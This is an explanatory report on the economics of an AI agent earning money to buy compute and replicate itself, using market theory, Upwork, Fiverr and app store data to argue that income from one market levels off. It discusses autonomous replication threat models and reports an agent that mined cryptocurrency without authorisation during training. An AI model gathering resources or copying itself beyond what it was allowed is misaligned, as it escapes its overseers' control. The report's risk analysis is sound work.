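# Why income from a single market levels off as one seller grows, and what that means for an AI earning money at scale

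## Why does income from one market level off as a seller grows?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to browse the web, write code, send messages and spend money, often without a person approving each step. Researchers who study the dangers of such agents often discuss a scenario in which an agent earns money online and spends it on computing power to run more copies of itself, which then earn more money. After enough rounds, the agent controls very large resources. This would be a concern whoever owned the agent, and more so if the agent were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its developers did not intend.

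The loop continues only if somebody buys what the copies make. A seller that keeps adding output to one market normally sees its income rise, then flatten, then fall. Economists explained why in the nineteenth century, and their reasoning applies to a software agent as much as to a factory.

### Who proposed the scenario

Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes post, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, describes a very large version of this. Karnofsky estimates that whoever trained the first AI with human-level skills could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. The copies could do paid work, buy or rent more hardware, and grow to a "population" of billions. Karnofsky admits that it is hard to tell how quickly they could make money from trading, but does not ask whether buyers would pay as much for the billionth worker as for the first. However,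 the post imagines a whole economy filling up with AI workers, who might also buy from one another, so the limits on a single market do not apply in the same way.

The following year, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, turned the idea into something evaluators could test. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, they named the relevant abilities "autonomous replication and adaptation". A system has these abilities to the extent that it can make money (their examples are freelance work and cybercrime), use the money to get computing power, install itself on new machines, and drop a strategy that isn't working. The UK AI Security Institute tests for much the same abilities with its RepliBench suite, which covers four capabilities, including getting the money or computing power to run new copies.

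Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that an agent can fund itself when its expected revenue over some period covers its operating costs, which they list as model inference, outside tools, cloud servers, transaction fees and the waste from failed attempts. Once its savings exceed the price of setting up another copy, it can buy the server space and set one up. The researchers concede that evidence of agents supporting themselves this way for long is limited, and they expect profit opportunities to decay.

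Writers on the forum LessWrong take the loop further. In *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?*, agents that earn more than they spend go on to "spread into every economic niche". In *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional forecast, 70 percent of the runaway AIs earn money, some of them only to make more copies, but they may reach a "saturation" point where bottlenecks make further growth difficult. Doubts about demand appear mostly in the comments. Under *The Agentic Clusterfuck*, a post about agents that pay for their own computing and multiply, one reader hoped that profit margins would narrow quickly once everybody tried it. Another argued that companies with cheaper computing would saturate the market for AI labour before an independent agent could establish itself.

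The March 2026 Axios article *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reported that a research team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba had unexpectedly found an agent trying to mine cryptocurrency without authorisation during its training. Mining needs no customers, but most other ways to earn money online do.

### What counts as one market

A niche is a market narrow enough that its products compete for the same buyers. Its boundary can be hard to draw. OpenStax's *How a Profit-Maximizing Monopoly Chooses Output and Price*, an economics textbook chapter, recounts how the US government accused DuPont in 1947 of monopolising cellophane. DuPont made 75 percent of the country's cellophane but had less than 20 percent of the market for flexible packaging materials. In 1956 the Supreme Court accepted flexible packaging materials as the relevant market and dismissed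 the case.

Competition authorities now often define a market by asking whether a sole seller of everything in it could profitably raise prices by a small but lasting amount. If the increase would be unprofitable because too many buyers would switch to something outside the market, the definition is too narrow. By that test, logo design for restaurants is probably not a separate market, because a restaurant can just as well hire a designer who usually draws logos for dentists.

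Niches differ in their market depth and demand ceiling. Market depth is how much a seller can add before the price moves by a given amount. If an extra 1,000 jobs a year lower the price of a job by a dollar, the depth is 1,000 jobs per dollar. The demand ceiling is the most that all buyers in a niche will spend in a year, however much is on offer.

Some markets already have many sellers but still have very little spending. AgentMarketIndex, in *How AI agent services make money*, tracks small online services that AI agents can call for a fee. In the 30 days to 2 December 2026, 96,056 of these services had measurable use, and all their calls together came to $74,931 at list price, or about 78 cents per service. At that rate, a seller who took over all of them would gross roughly $900,000 a year. These figures multiply calls by published prices, so actual receipts may differ. Spending in such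 a young market could grow a lot, but adding more services would not obviously make it grow.

One seller rarely gets all of a niche's spending. The accessible share is the part that one seller can realistically win, and for a newcomer it can be close to zero. Bottleneck Labs, a company that tests agents on real businesses, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model a working phone app and 24 hours to grow it. *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes how the agent made several legitimate improvements to the code but spent most of the day looking for ways to reach customers. The app went from 61 users to 66 and took in no new revenue. In a follow-up test, described in *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), the company gave seven models $300 and a computer each for 72 hours. None of them earned anything, and together they ran up about $2,800 in inference charges. One to three days is too short to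 expect much of a business, but in the first test at least, the agent had enough programming capacity.

Those inference charges are an example of compute cost, the cost of running an agent copy (one running instance of the agent) for the time a job takes. Qu and colleagues mention systems that report running costs of about a dollar an hour, while the seven agents at Bottleneck Labs averaged between five and six dollars an hour, and nearly all of them chose to sleep for most of the test. At those rates, $10 of compute buys about two to ten hours of an agent's time.

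A seller growing within a niche faces three limits. It has to accept lower prices to sell more. The platforms it sells through restrict how many accounts it may hold and how much it may publish. Buyers also have limited money and attention, whatever the price. The price limit is the most general because it applies even to a seller with no rivals and no platform.

### How a lower price eats into revenue

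OpenStax illustrates the effect with an invented drug company, HealthPill, that is the only seller in its market. HealthPill can sell one batch of pills for $1,200. To sell two, it must cut the price to $1,100 each, which brings in $2,200, so the second batch adds only $1,000. Revenue climbs to $4,200 at six batches, stays there at seven, and drops to $4,000 at eight. The eighth batch brings in $500, but selling it means charging $100 less for each of the other seven.

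Economists call this net effect marginal revenue, the change in a seller's total revenue from selling one more unit, counting the lower price on its other units. For HealthPill, it is $1,200 for the first batch, zero for the seventh and minus $200 for the eighth.

How quickly marginal revenue falls depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. Elasticity and the size of a niche together determine market depth. With e = 2, a one percent price cut raises demand by about 1,000 jobs a year in a niche of 50,000, and by about a million in a niche of 50 million.

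Suppose that e is the same at every price. The quantity that buyers take is then proportional to P^(−e), where P is the price. Turn that around, and the price at which a seller can clear q units is proportional to q^(−1/e). Revenue is price times quantity, so it grows in proportion to

q^(1 − 1/e)

Doubling output therefore multiplies revenue by 2^(1 − 1/e). Revenue rises by about 41% when e = 2, stays the same when e = 1, and halves when e = 0.5.

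Some measured elasticities are above one and others are below it. *Competition Economics*, a set of teaching notes on antitrust law, reproduces several from *Introduction to Economic Analysis* (2009), a textbook by Preston McAfee and Tracy Lewis. The right-hand column below shows the formula's result for each, assuming the elasticity holds over the whole range.

| Product | Elasticity | Revenue after output doubles |
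|---|---|---|
| Taxi rides, short run | 0.6 | × 0.63 |
| Gasoline, long run | 0.7 | × 0.74 |
| Chevrolet cars | 4.0 | × 1.68 |
| Fresh tomatoes | 4.6 | × 1.72 |

The Chevrolet figure is high largely because a buyer who dislikes the price can buy a Ford. Cars as a whole have fewer substitutes than any one make, so demand for them responds less to price. A small seller can at first draw many customers away from close substitutes by charging slightly less. Once it has won most of those customers, it can grow only by attracting people who were not buying at all, and they are usually harder to persuade. Forecasts based on a seller's early growth therefore tend to overestimate its later growth.

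The formula for marginal revenue takes only a few lines. Revenue is R = P × q, and P itself depends on q. One more unit brings in its own price and also shifts the price of every unit the seller was already selling:

MR = P + q × (dP/dq)

By definition e = −(dq/dP) × (P/q). Rearranging gives q × (dP/dq) = −P/e, and so

MR = P(1 − 1/e)

If the price elasticity of demand, e, is 2, one more job sold at $50 adds $25 to the seller's revenue. If e is 1, it adds nothing, and if e is below 1, it reduces revenue. A sensible sole seller never stays where e is below 1, because it could raise its price, do less work and take in more money. Georgiadis derives the matching rule for profit in *Pricing Behavior*, a set of lecture notes from Northwestern University. A sole seller's best price exceeds the cost of the last unit by 1/e of the price, which is half the price when e = 2 and a quarter when e = 4.

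Most sellers do have rivals, which softens the effect. Let a seller account for a share s of everything sold in the niche, and let its rivals hold their output fixed. One more unit pushes the market price down just as far as before, but the seller loses money only on its own units. The rivals absorb the rest of the loss. Replacing total output with the seller's share of it gives

MR = P(1 − s/e)

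This result comes from the Cournot model, named after the French mathematician Augustin Cournot, in which each seller decides how much to produce and their combined output determines the price. *Cournot Oligopoly*, a section of McAfee and Lewis's textbook, states the result in terms of margins. A seller's margin, as a fraction of the price, equals its market share divided by the elasticity of demand.

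In a niche with e = 1, a seller with one percent of the niche gains 99 cents for each extra dollar it bills. At ten percent it gains 90 cents, at half the niche 50 cents, and at the whole niche nothing. A small seller can double its output several times and see almost no sign of a ceiling, which is one reason to be careful with arguments that multiply one agent's earnings by a million.

The formula assumes that rivals don't react, which may be wrong. The price falls less than the formula implies if they cut back, and can fall much more if they undercut. Georgiadis considers an extreme case where two sellers offer identical products at identical cost and either could serve the whole market. Each gains by slightly undercutting the other, until the price reaches cost and neither makes a profit. Georgiadis calls this "tough to believe" and lists the usual reasons sellers avoid it: they have limited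 capacity, their products differ, or they watch one another's prices over time and learn not to undercut. Limited capacity gives little protection to an agent that can start new copies on rented servers.

### A niche with one seller

Imagine a niche for some online job, say tidying up spreadsheets for small firms, in which a single AI agent is the only seller. The price at which it can sell q jobs a year is

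P = 100 − q/1,000 dollars

No buyer would pay more than about $100 for a job. Even if the jobs were free, buyers would want only 100,000 a year. Each job costs $10 in compute.

Revenue is 100q − q²/1,000, and marginal revenue is 100 − q/500. Marginal revenue reaches zero at 50,000 jobs, where the price is $50 and revenue is $2.5 million, the demand ceiling of this niche if everyone pays the same price. Profit peaks earlier, where one more job adds as much revenue as it costs. Setting 100 − q/500 equal to the $10 cost of a job gives 45,000 jobs at $55 each. Revenue is then $2.475 million, compute costs $450,000, and the seller keeps $2.025 million.

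| Jobs a year | Price | Revenue | Compute cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $90.00 | $900,000 | $100,000 | $800,000 |
| 22,500 | $77.50 | $1,743,750 | $225,000 | $1,518,750 |
| 45,000 | $55.00 | $2,475,000 | $450,000 | $2,025,000 |
| 50,000 | $50.00 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,000,000 |
| 90,000 | $10.00 | $900,000 | $900,000 | $0 |

Going from 22,500 jobs to 45,000 doubles the work and raises profit by a third. Doubling again wipes the profit out.

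Suppose that one copy of the agent completes 1,000 jobs a year, so that 45 copies earn the maximum profit. Adding a 46th would lower the price per job from $55 to $54. The new copy would bring in $54,000, but the other 45 would bring in $45,000 less than before. The owner's revenue would rise by $9,000 and the compute bill by $10,000, leaving the owner $1,000 worse off. Having more copies available therefore adds nothing to what the owner can earn in this niche, because the agent has run out of buyers who will pay enough and can't create more by working harder.

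Considered on its own, the 46th copy would look profitable, bringing in $54,000 and costing $10,000. It would easily pass the break-even test of Qu and colleagues, which measures whether a copy covers its own costs, not whether it adds to what its owner already earns. Every copy up to the 90th would at least break even. If copies competed with each other and kept multiplying as long as each could cover its own costs, they would drive the price down to $10 and have no profit left to spend on growth.

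### Revenue, profit and wealth

In the spreadsheet niche, the ceiling is $2.5 million a year for revenue and $2.025 million for profit. The revenue ceiling depends only on the buyers, while the profit ceiling also depends on the cost of compute and rises toward the revenue ceiling as compute gets cheaper. If compute were free, the agent would do 50,000 jobs and keep the whole $2.5 million. Eliminating its running cost would therefore add $475,000 a year to its profit, and further hardware improvements would add nothing in this niche.

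Other niches limit a seller's profit but, in theory, not its revenue. Suppose demand in one niche has a constant elasticity of 2, 1,000 jobs sell at $100 each, and compute again costs $10 a job. At 25,000 jobs, the price is $20, revenue is $500,000, and profit reaches its maximum of $250,000. At 100,000 jobs, revenue has doubled to $1 million, but the price has dropped to $10, leaving no profit. Revenue would keep rising slowly after that until buyers' budgets ran out, but the seller would lose more money with each additional job. Cheaper compute matters far more here than in the spreadsheet niche because demand grows so strongly as prices fall. Halving the cost of a job doubles the highest possible profit.

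All of these figures assume that every buyer pays the same price. A seller who negotiates with each client separately can earn more, because it can keep charging $90 to a client who would pay that much while taking on another at $20. If the spreadsheet agent could find out the most each buyer would pay, and charge that, it would do 90,000 jobs, collect $4.95 million and keep $4.05 million, twice its single-price profit. An agent that is good at reading clients might capture some of this extra profit, but probably not all of it, since clients compare quotes and have good reason to hide what they would pay. Even with perfect information, the agent couldn't make more than $4.05 million in this niche, because no remaining buyer would pay the $10 that another job costs to do.

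Wealth can keep growing after yearly income levels off. An agent that clears $2.025 million a year and saves all of it has $20.25 million after ten years, and more if it invests well. To increase its income, it has to put the savings into a market other than tidying spreadsheets, where 45,000 jobs is already the best it can do at a single price. By saving alone, the agent would take almost five hundred years to reach a billion dollars.

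## How much can one seller earn from online freelance work?

Kinniment and colleagues gave freelance work as one example of how an agent might make money. It suits software well because the buyers are already online, many of the jobs are small, and the finished product is usually a file. The market also has good public figures, because the companies behind two of the best-known platforms report client spending to shareholders every quarter.

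### What clients spend

On Upwork, clients post jobs and freelancers send proposals, or clients search profiles and invite freelancers. The company measures its size by gross services volume, the total clients pay through the platform before Upwork takes its fees. Upwork (2026) reported $914 million for the third quarter of 2026, or about $3.7 billion a year. To bill a billion dollars a year, one seller would need about 27 percent of all the work on the platform, from accounting to translation. The average active client spends $5,418 a year, so the seller would need all the spending of about 185,000 average clients.

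The seller would also have to pay the platform. Upwork's revenue for the quarter was $186 million, about 20 cents for each dollar that clients spent. If all of that comes out of freelancers' earnings, freelancers together keep roughly $2.9 billion a year, and one seller would need to win about a third of what clients spend there to earn $1 billion after fees.

Fiverr, where sellers mostly list services at a fixed price, is much smaller. Edgeman (2026), in *Fiverr International Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*, reports 2.4 million active buyers who spend an average of $373 a year, or about $895 million in total. Fiverr keeps 28.2 percent of this, so a single seller that did every job on the platform would receive about $640 million a year. The spending figure covers the previous twelve months. Fiverr's marketplace revenue in the latest quarter, $55.4 million, suggests that buyers are now spending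 slightly under $800 million a year.

Estimates for all platforms together are much less certain. Grand View Research's *Freelance Platforms Market* puts the total at $6.37 billion in 2025, while TechSci Research puts it at $9.32 billion. The table treats both as client spending.

| Market | Client spending a year | Share needed to bill $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Fiverr | $0.9 billion | More than all of it |
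| Upwork | $3.7 billion | 27% |
| Upwork and Fiverr together | $4.6 billion | 22% |
| All platforms, Grand View Research | $6.4 billion | 16% |
| All platforms, TechSci Research | $9.3 billion | 11% |

If the two research firms counted only the fees that platforms keep, client spending would be several times larger, and a billion dollars would be between 2 and 4 percent of it. Older figures don't settle whether the firms counted fees or spending. The World Bank's *Working Without Borders* cites an estimate of $2 billion for 2013, and Staffing Industry Analysts put platforms that sell mainly to businesses at $6.4 billion in 2017. The 2017 and 2025 figures together would mean that the market barely grew in eight years, so the firms are probably measuring different things. Both recent estimates come with forecasts of about 18 percent growth a year, which is hard to reconcile with what Upwork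 and Fiverr now report.

Both platforms cover many niches. Upwork has about a hundred subcategories, so the average one has a demand ceiling of about $36 million a year at current prices. Fiverr has more than 750 categories, and the average ceiling is about $1.2 million, half the size of the invented spreadsheet niche. Spending is surely very uneven across categories, and web development must be worth many times more than most. But a seller that dominated one typical category on either platform would still be a small business relative to the scale this report considers.

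Companies buy a lot of freelance work elsewhere. Upwork's chief executive, Hayden Brown, says that large firms spend about $650 billion on contingent labour (temporary and contract workers) and that about 10 percent of this, or $65 billion, has historically gone to freelancers, as PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand* reports. A billion dollars is about 1.5 percent of that $65 billion. The widest definition covers agency staff, consultants and every kind of independent contractor, and on that definition the total was $3.8 trillion in 2022, according to Outsource Accelerator's *Gig economy soars to $3.8 trillion in 2022*. An online agent can't reach most of that, since much of it pays for a person on site.

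### What AI has done to demand

Upwork's volume has fallen by about 10 percent in a year, from $1,017.7 million in the third quarter of 2025 (Upwork, 2025). In the second quarter of 2026 the yearly decline was only 3.6 percent. Fiverr's marketplace revenue fell more, by 24.7 percent in the year to the third quarter, and the company lost about a quarter of its active buyers.

Both companies say that AI is taking over the cheapest work. In its August results, Upwork (2026) said that lower-complexity work "continues to shift toward automation". In the July results from Fiverr (2026), Micha Kaufman, who runs the company, described AI as absorbing "high-volume, low-value, transactional tasks". Upwork had previously identified about 10 percent of its volume as more exposed to automation, and Brown told analysts in August that this part was eroding faster than expected.

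Ten percent of Upwork's current volume is about $370 million a year. This is presumably the work that an AI agent could take on most easily, but a seller that won all of it would still be far short of a billion dollars. Demand for freelancers also shrinks when clients use chatbots themselves. A client who used to pay $30 for a product description and now gets one from a chatbot no longer buys them from any freelancer, which lowers the demand ceiling of the niche.

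Both companies also blame the decline on changes in web search, which now sends them fewer visitors. Kaufman told analysts that Fiverr has a "funnel problem", not a talent problem. This makes it hard to tell how much of the lost spending went to AI tools and how much belonged to clients who never found the site.

Some kinds of work are growing. Upwork's volume from freelancers with AI skills rose by 55 percent in a year, to $112 million in the third quarter. Excluding those freelancers, the platform's volume fell by about 15 percent, from roughly $945 million to $802 million. Part of this shift may only reflect freelancers adding AI skills to their profiles. A different measure, volume from AI-related work, grew by 22 percent in the second quarter, to an annual rate of about $330 million.

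Contracts are also getting bigger. On Upwork, the number of contracts worth $100,000 or more rose by 7 percent in a year, and the average volume per contract rose by 9 percent. On Fiverr, projects of at least $1,000 now account for 16 percent of spending on completed projects.

According to PYMNTS, many smaller businesses want to hire someone who can apply AI to their particular industry or workflow. Others hire people to finish or repair what an AI tool started, for example by turning generated code into a working website or correcting a machine translation. An agent might eventually do these jobs too, but for now the client has often already tried a model and wants something it didn't provide.

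AI agents are also becoming customers. In August, Upwork launched a connection that lets them draft job posts and search for freelancers. Its volume grew by more than 150 percent between September and October, but Upwork did not give the amount. If agents became large buyers of freelance work, they would raise the demand ceiling, but for now they are using Upwork to hire human freelancers.

### Price counts for more, and profiles for less

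Each seller could still earn well in a shrinking market. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) looked for signs that clients had started to treat freelancers as interchangeable. They followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

For each quarter, the researchers trained a model to predict how many contracts a freelancer would win from four groups of information: how freelancers describe themselves, their education and work history, their reputation on the platform, and their posted hourly rate. To measure each group's importance, they fitted the model with every possible combination of the four and averaged how much the prediction changed when they added that group. They also compared occupations by exposure to AI, meaning the share of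 tasks that a language model could help someone finish in half the time or less. Photography scores 0.02, accounting 0.20 and legal translation 0.80.

The table shows how the most exposed categories changed relative to categories with no exposure.

| Measure | Whole period after ChatGPT | April 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts per freelancer | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Importance of profile and reputation | −7.8% | −10.1% |
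| Importance of price | +1.1% | +1.8% |
| Lead of freelancers with strong profiles | −6.2% | −10.3% |
| Lead of higher-priced freelancers | −3.2% | −7.9% |

The second row is weaker evidence than it looks. The four measures of importance add up to predicted demand, and demand fell in the exposed categories, so at least one measure had to fall. The importance of price did not have to rise, though. Work shifted toward cheaper freelancers, which is evidence against the explanation that clients had started to treat a high rate as a sign of quality. That shift is clear in the final year but too small to distinguish from chance over the whole period.

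The effects are modest, and the data have some gaps. Siddiq and Zhang had only one snapshot of each profile, from March 2026, so they couldn't see freelancers who had already closed their accounts. They also had posted hourly rates rather than the prices clients paid, and 61 percent of the contracts were for a fixed price. Still, nearly every effect was larger in the last year than over the whole period, so the changes are still under way.

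Earlier studies found losses in the same kinds of work. Hui, Reshef and Zhou reported in 2024 that freelancers in occupations exposed to the new AI tools won about 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 percent less. Top workers also lost work and income, and in some occupations they lost more than others. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu reported in 2025 that job posts for automation-prone writing and coding work fell by about 21 percent relative to posts for work that relies on manual skills. Both studies cover the first months after ChatGPT's release, when the models were far weaker than they are now.

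This partly helps an AI agent looking for work, because it has no degree or ten-year work history, and clients in exposed categories now care less about both. It can also charge very little. However, every other cheap seller has the same advantage. The demand facing each seller is becoming more elastic, so a small price cut wins more clients than it used to, and a rival's small price cut takes more of them away.

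Getting started would still be hard. The freelancers in the study had all won at least one contract in 2022, but they won none in 52 percent of the quarters. The average was just over two contracts a quarter, so a minority of freelancers got most of the work. Even if the platform let one operator open a thousand accounts, together they would probably earn less than a thousand times the average freelancer's income.

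### Why pay for a model you can run yourself?

Unlike a human translator, who does work the client can't do, an agent that runs on a publicly available model sells something the client could get from the same model, usually for the price of the compute. The client therefore has a reason to hire the agent only if doing so saves time or reduces risk.

Let c be the compute cost of a job. Let T be the value of the client's time saved by hiring a seller instead of instructing the model and checking the result personally. Let R be the reduction in expected losses from mistakes. The most that a sensible client will pay is

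P = c + T + R

Suppose a small firm wants a product manual in Spanish, and the model can translate it for $2 of compute. Doing it in-house takes 45 minutes of an employee's time, while briefing a seller and checking the result takes 15. At $60 an hour, hiring the seller saves $30 of that time. Suppose a careful seller also catches errors that would have cost the firm $10 on average. The firm also avoids the $2 of compute, so the seller can charge up to $42 and keep up to $40 after paying for its own compute.

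Then a better model comes out that needs less instruction and makes fewer mistakes. Hiring a seller now saves the firm only five minutes, worth $5, and $3 of expected losses. The highest price the firm will pay drops to $10, while the seller's cost stays at $2, so the seller loses about three quarters of its income from the job.

This is only the upper limit. If several sellers offer the same model with the same checking, they will undercut one another until the price falls toward the cost of compute and checking. A seller with an established name can keep its price higher for longer, because the client is partly buying the assurance that someone will fix the job if it goes wrong. An anonymous agent with no track record can offer little of that assurance.

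Clients don't always know what a model can do, and some would rather pay than learn. Brown's remark that small businesses lack people who understand how to apply AI suggests that T can be large in practice. T may also shrink more slowly than models improve, since habits take time to change. A seller with private data, or with a stronger model than its clients could get, could escape the limit and raise its price toward what a human would charge for the same work.

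But clients of freelance platforms have easy access to AI models. They can now use both Fiverr and Upwork from inside ChatGPT and Claude, and Edgeman reports that Fiverr's sales to first-time buyers who arrive through AI tools grew by about 64 percent in a quarter. These buyers already have a capable model open when they decide to hire somebody.

### How much of the work can agents complete?

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, tested AI agents on 240 real projects collected from freelancers in fields such as architecture, game development, video and data analysis. The projects had taken professionals about 29 hours on average. Each agent received the same brief and files as the human, and evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at launch, Manus,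 succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. Common failures included poor quality, missing parts and files that would not open.

Agents have improved a great deal since then, so 2.5 percent doesn't describe what they can do at the end of 2026. But the exact score matters less for income than one might expect, because a higher score raises the share of freelance work an agent could compete for without raising the amount clients spend. If the model is on sale to the public, rival sellers and the clients themselves also get the same improvement on the same day. Even an agent that could complete every project on Upwork would be limited to a market of $3.7 billion a year, which would probably shrink soon afterwards.

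An agent might earn a lot after a model becomes able to do a type of job but before most clients realise it. The collapse of the cheapest work on both platforms suggests that this period is fairly short for simple tasks. It could be longer for large projects, where clients need more evidence before trusting a model with the job.

### North Korea's remote IT workers

One seller, North Korea's government, already runs thousands of remote workers and collects their pay. For years it has placed IT workers in freelance contracts and remote jobs with foreign companies that don't know whom they are hiring. In March 2024, the UN panel of experts on North Korea put the income at between $250 million and $600 million a year, and the number of workers at more than 3,000 abroad and about 1,000 inside the country.

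The UN panel's figures work out at roughly $62,500 to $150,000 a year per worker. That range is consistent with a May 2022 advisory in which the US State Department, Treasury and FBI said that some individuals earned more than $300,000 a year and that teams could bring in more than $3 million. At the panel's average rates, an operator would need about 6,700 to 16,000 workers to collect a billion dollars a year.

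A single operator can earn hundreds of millions of dollars from remote work, as North Korea did by spreading its workers across many employers in a very deep market. Companies around the world employ millions of programmers, so 4,000 more make no visible difference to programmers' pay. Many of the North Koreans also held ordinary remote jobs, which pay far more than the typical order on Fiverr.

An AI operator could try to copy this with agents in place of people, at much lower running costs. Sanctions, prosecutions, and identity checks by platforms and employers would be a problem for it too. The bigger difference is the price it could charge. North Korea's income depends on employers who pay the normal rate for a human programmer because they believe they are hiring one and have no cheaper way to do the work. Once an employer can run an equally good agent itself, it has no reason to pay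 $100,000 a year for someone else's. If pay for this kind of work fell to a tenth of what it is now, an operation the size of North Korea's would bring in between $25 million and $60 million a year.

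## What happened in app stores when the number of new apps doubled?

An agent could sell finished software instead of its labour. A translator has to do new work for each client, but a developer can sell the same app to many people. Income from apps depends less on how many hours the seller can work and more on how many people find, install and pay for the app. Between early 2025 and spring 2026, the number of new apps reaching Apple's App Store each month roughly doubled, so we can now check whether releasing more apps brings in more users.

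*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how much AI tools increase developers' software output and how much people use the new apps.

### More code, but not many more releases

The three economists followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and looked at three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete, which became popular in 2022, suggests code as the developer types. Some newer agents write and edit code while the developer watches, and others do a whole task and return the result later.

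Developers often pick up a new tool just as they start a busy period, so a simple before-and-after comparison would credit the tool with work they would have done anyway. The researchers therefore paired each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier and compared how the two changed over the next 30 weeks. Going back a year also kept the comparison group free of people who were already using AI without leaving a trace in public code. As a check, the researchers ran the same comparison for two tools that contain no AI. They found no lasting effect from GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, but a 23 percent increase for Docker, which packages software to run on different machines.

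With all three generations of AI tools, developers made 180 percent more commits (saved sets of code changes) but only 30 percent more releases (finished versions that other people can install).

| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, model | All three tools, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | × 3.28 | (starting point) | × 17.3 |
| Files changed | × 1.51 | × 1.54 | × 3.9 |
| Commits | × 1.36 | × 1.30 | × 2.8 |
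| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | × 1.11 | × 1.19 | × 2.5 |
| Projects | × 1.14 | × 1.13 | × 1.5 |
| Releases | × 1.10 | × 1.09 | × 1.3 |

The right-hand column adds up effects that the researchers estimated separately for each generation. Agents that work on their own contribute nothing to the last figure, because they couldn't publish a release themselves. The numbers are averages of each developer's percentage change, and the least active developers gained the most. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55 percent, but together they produce only 11 percent more.

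Demirer and colleagues put the gap between code and releases down to human bottlenecks. Somebody still has to review the code, fit it into the rest of the project and decide that it is ready. In their model, each stage combines the work arriving from the stage before with the effort that people put in at this one. If the incoming work grows by a factor A and the effort stays the same, the stage's output grows by a factor

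G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when the incoming work rises by one percent. σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra incoming work can make up for a lack of effort. It is unrelated to the price elasticity of demand. When σ is zero, a stage needs incoming work and effort in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers. When σ is one or more, enough extra code could make up for any shortage of reviewers.

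The autocomplete results fit best with θ at about 0.75 and σ at about 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. As A grows, A^(−3) shrinks toward zero, so G cannot exceed 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.59. Applying the formula to each of the five later stages in turn predicts that autocomplete's 3.28-fold increase in code would raise releases by about 9.1 percent, and that unlimited free code would raise them by only 9.5 percent.

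The researchers call the model highly stylised. It uses the same two parameters at every stage and assumes that people don't shift their effort to the stages with a backlog. Agents also did better than the formula predicts for a tool that only writes code, because they help with the later stages too. Demirer, whom Eastwood interviewed for the MIT Sloan article *AI boosts worker productivity*, expects AI to clear many of the remaining bottlenecks, except where the work depends on technical or institutional knowledge. The developers in the study started using agents in 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. If human review were the only limit on income from software, that limit might not last long.

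### New apps got no more use in total

For the second half of the study, the researchers collected monthly data on four software marketplaces up to May 2026. They left out apps from Apple, Google, Microsoft and Samsung, which often come pre-installed. For each month's new apps, they added up the group's total use in its first three months. They measured use by installs on Google Play and the Chrome Web Store, which offers add-ons for Google's browser. They couldn't see installs on the App Store, so they counted user ratings there.

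| Store | New apps a month, before | New apps a month, 2026 | Total early use of new apps | Share with a tiny audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App Store | 30,000 to 50,000 | About 100,000 | Roughly flat | 79% → 86% (under 10 ratings) |
| Google Play | 42,000 | About 60,000 | Roughly flat | Small rise (100 installs or fewer) |
| Chrome Web Store | 5,000 | About 13,000 | Falling, as it was before | 18% → 31% (under 10 installs) |

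Google Play is the hardest of these to interpret because the number of new apps each month had been falling for years, from more than 120,000 in mid-2020, and Google removes far more apps than the other stores do. Chrome's growth began in 2024, before coding agents became common. SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, showed no surge.

If twice as many apps share the same total use, the average new app gets half as much. Extra supply pushed the price down in the invented spreadsheet niche, but most apps are free to install, so in app stores it mainly reduces the number of users per app. A small seller could still gain by launching more apps, since many of the users it won would otherwise have gone to other newcomers. But those newcomers have the same coding tools and can do the same.

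Demirer and colleagues considered three ways the extra apps could have been valuable even though use stayed flat. One is that a few became big hits. A hit on the scale of a popular game would have raised the total for its month, and the totals didn't rise.

Another is the long tail, the idea that many obscure products can add up to a large market even though each sells little. Brynjolfsson, Hu and Smith made this case in 2003 for online booksellers, which offered far more titles than any shop could stock. There is some evidence of a long tail among AI-written books, but in app stores even thousands of tiny audiences would have raised the total if they had added to the existing ones.

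The remaining possibility, better matching, seems unlikely. People have limited free time, so someone who finds a budgeting app that suits them better may use it in place of another. Total use could then stay flat while users became happier. But the extra apps should still have found at least small audiences, and instead the share with almost no audience rose in all three stores.

This last argument is weaker than the other two because the share of apps that find an audience can fall while their number rises. Suppose monthly launches on the App Store went from 50,000 to 100,000 while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21 to 14 percent. The number of such apps would still have risen from 10,500 to 14,000. About 3,500 of the 50,000 extra apps, or 7 percent, would correspond to a new audience of some size, while the rest would add almost nothing. Some users in that new audience may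 well have found a better match.

### Too little attention, or too many bad apps?

Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps failed because people had no attention to spare or because the apps weren't good enough. If quality was the problem, a better AI agent selling software could solve it by making better apps, but if people had no attention to spare, the agent could win users mainly by taking them from other sellers.

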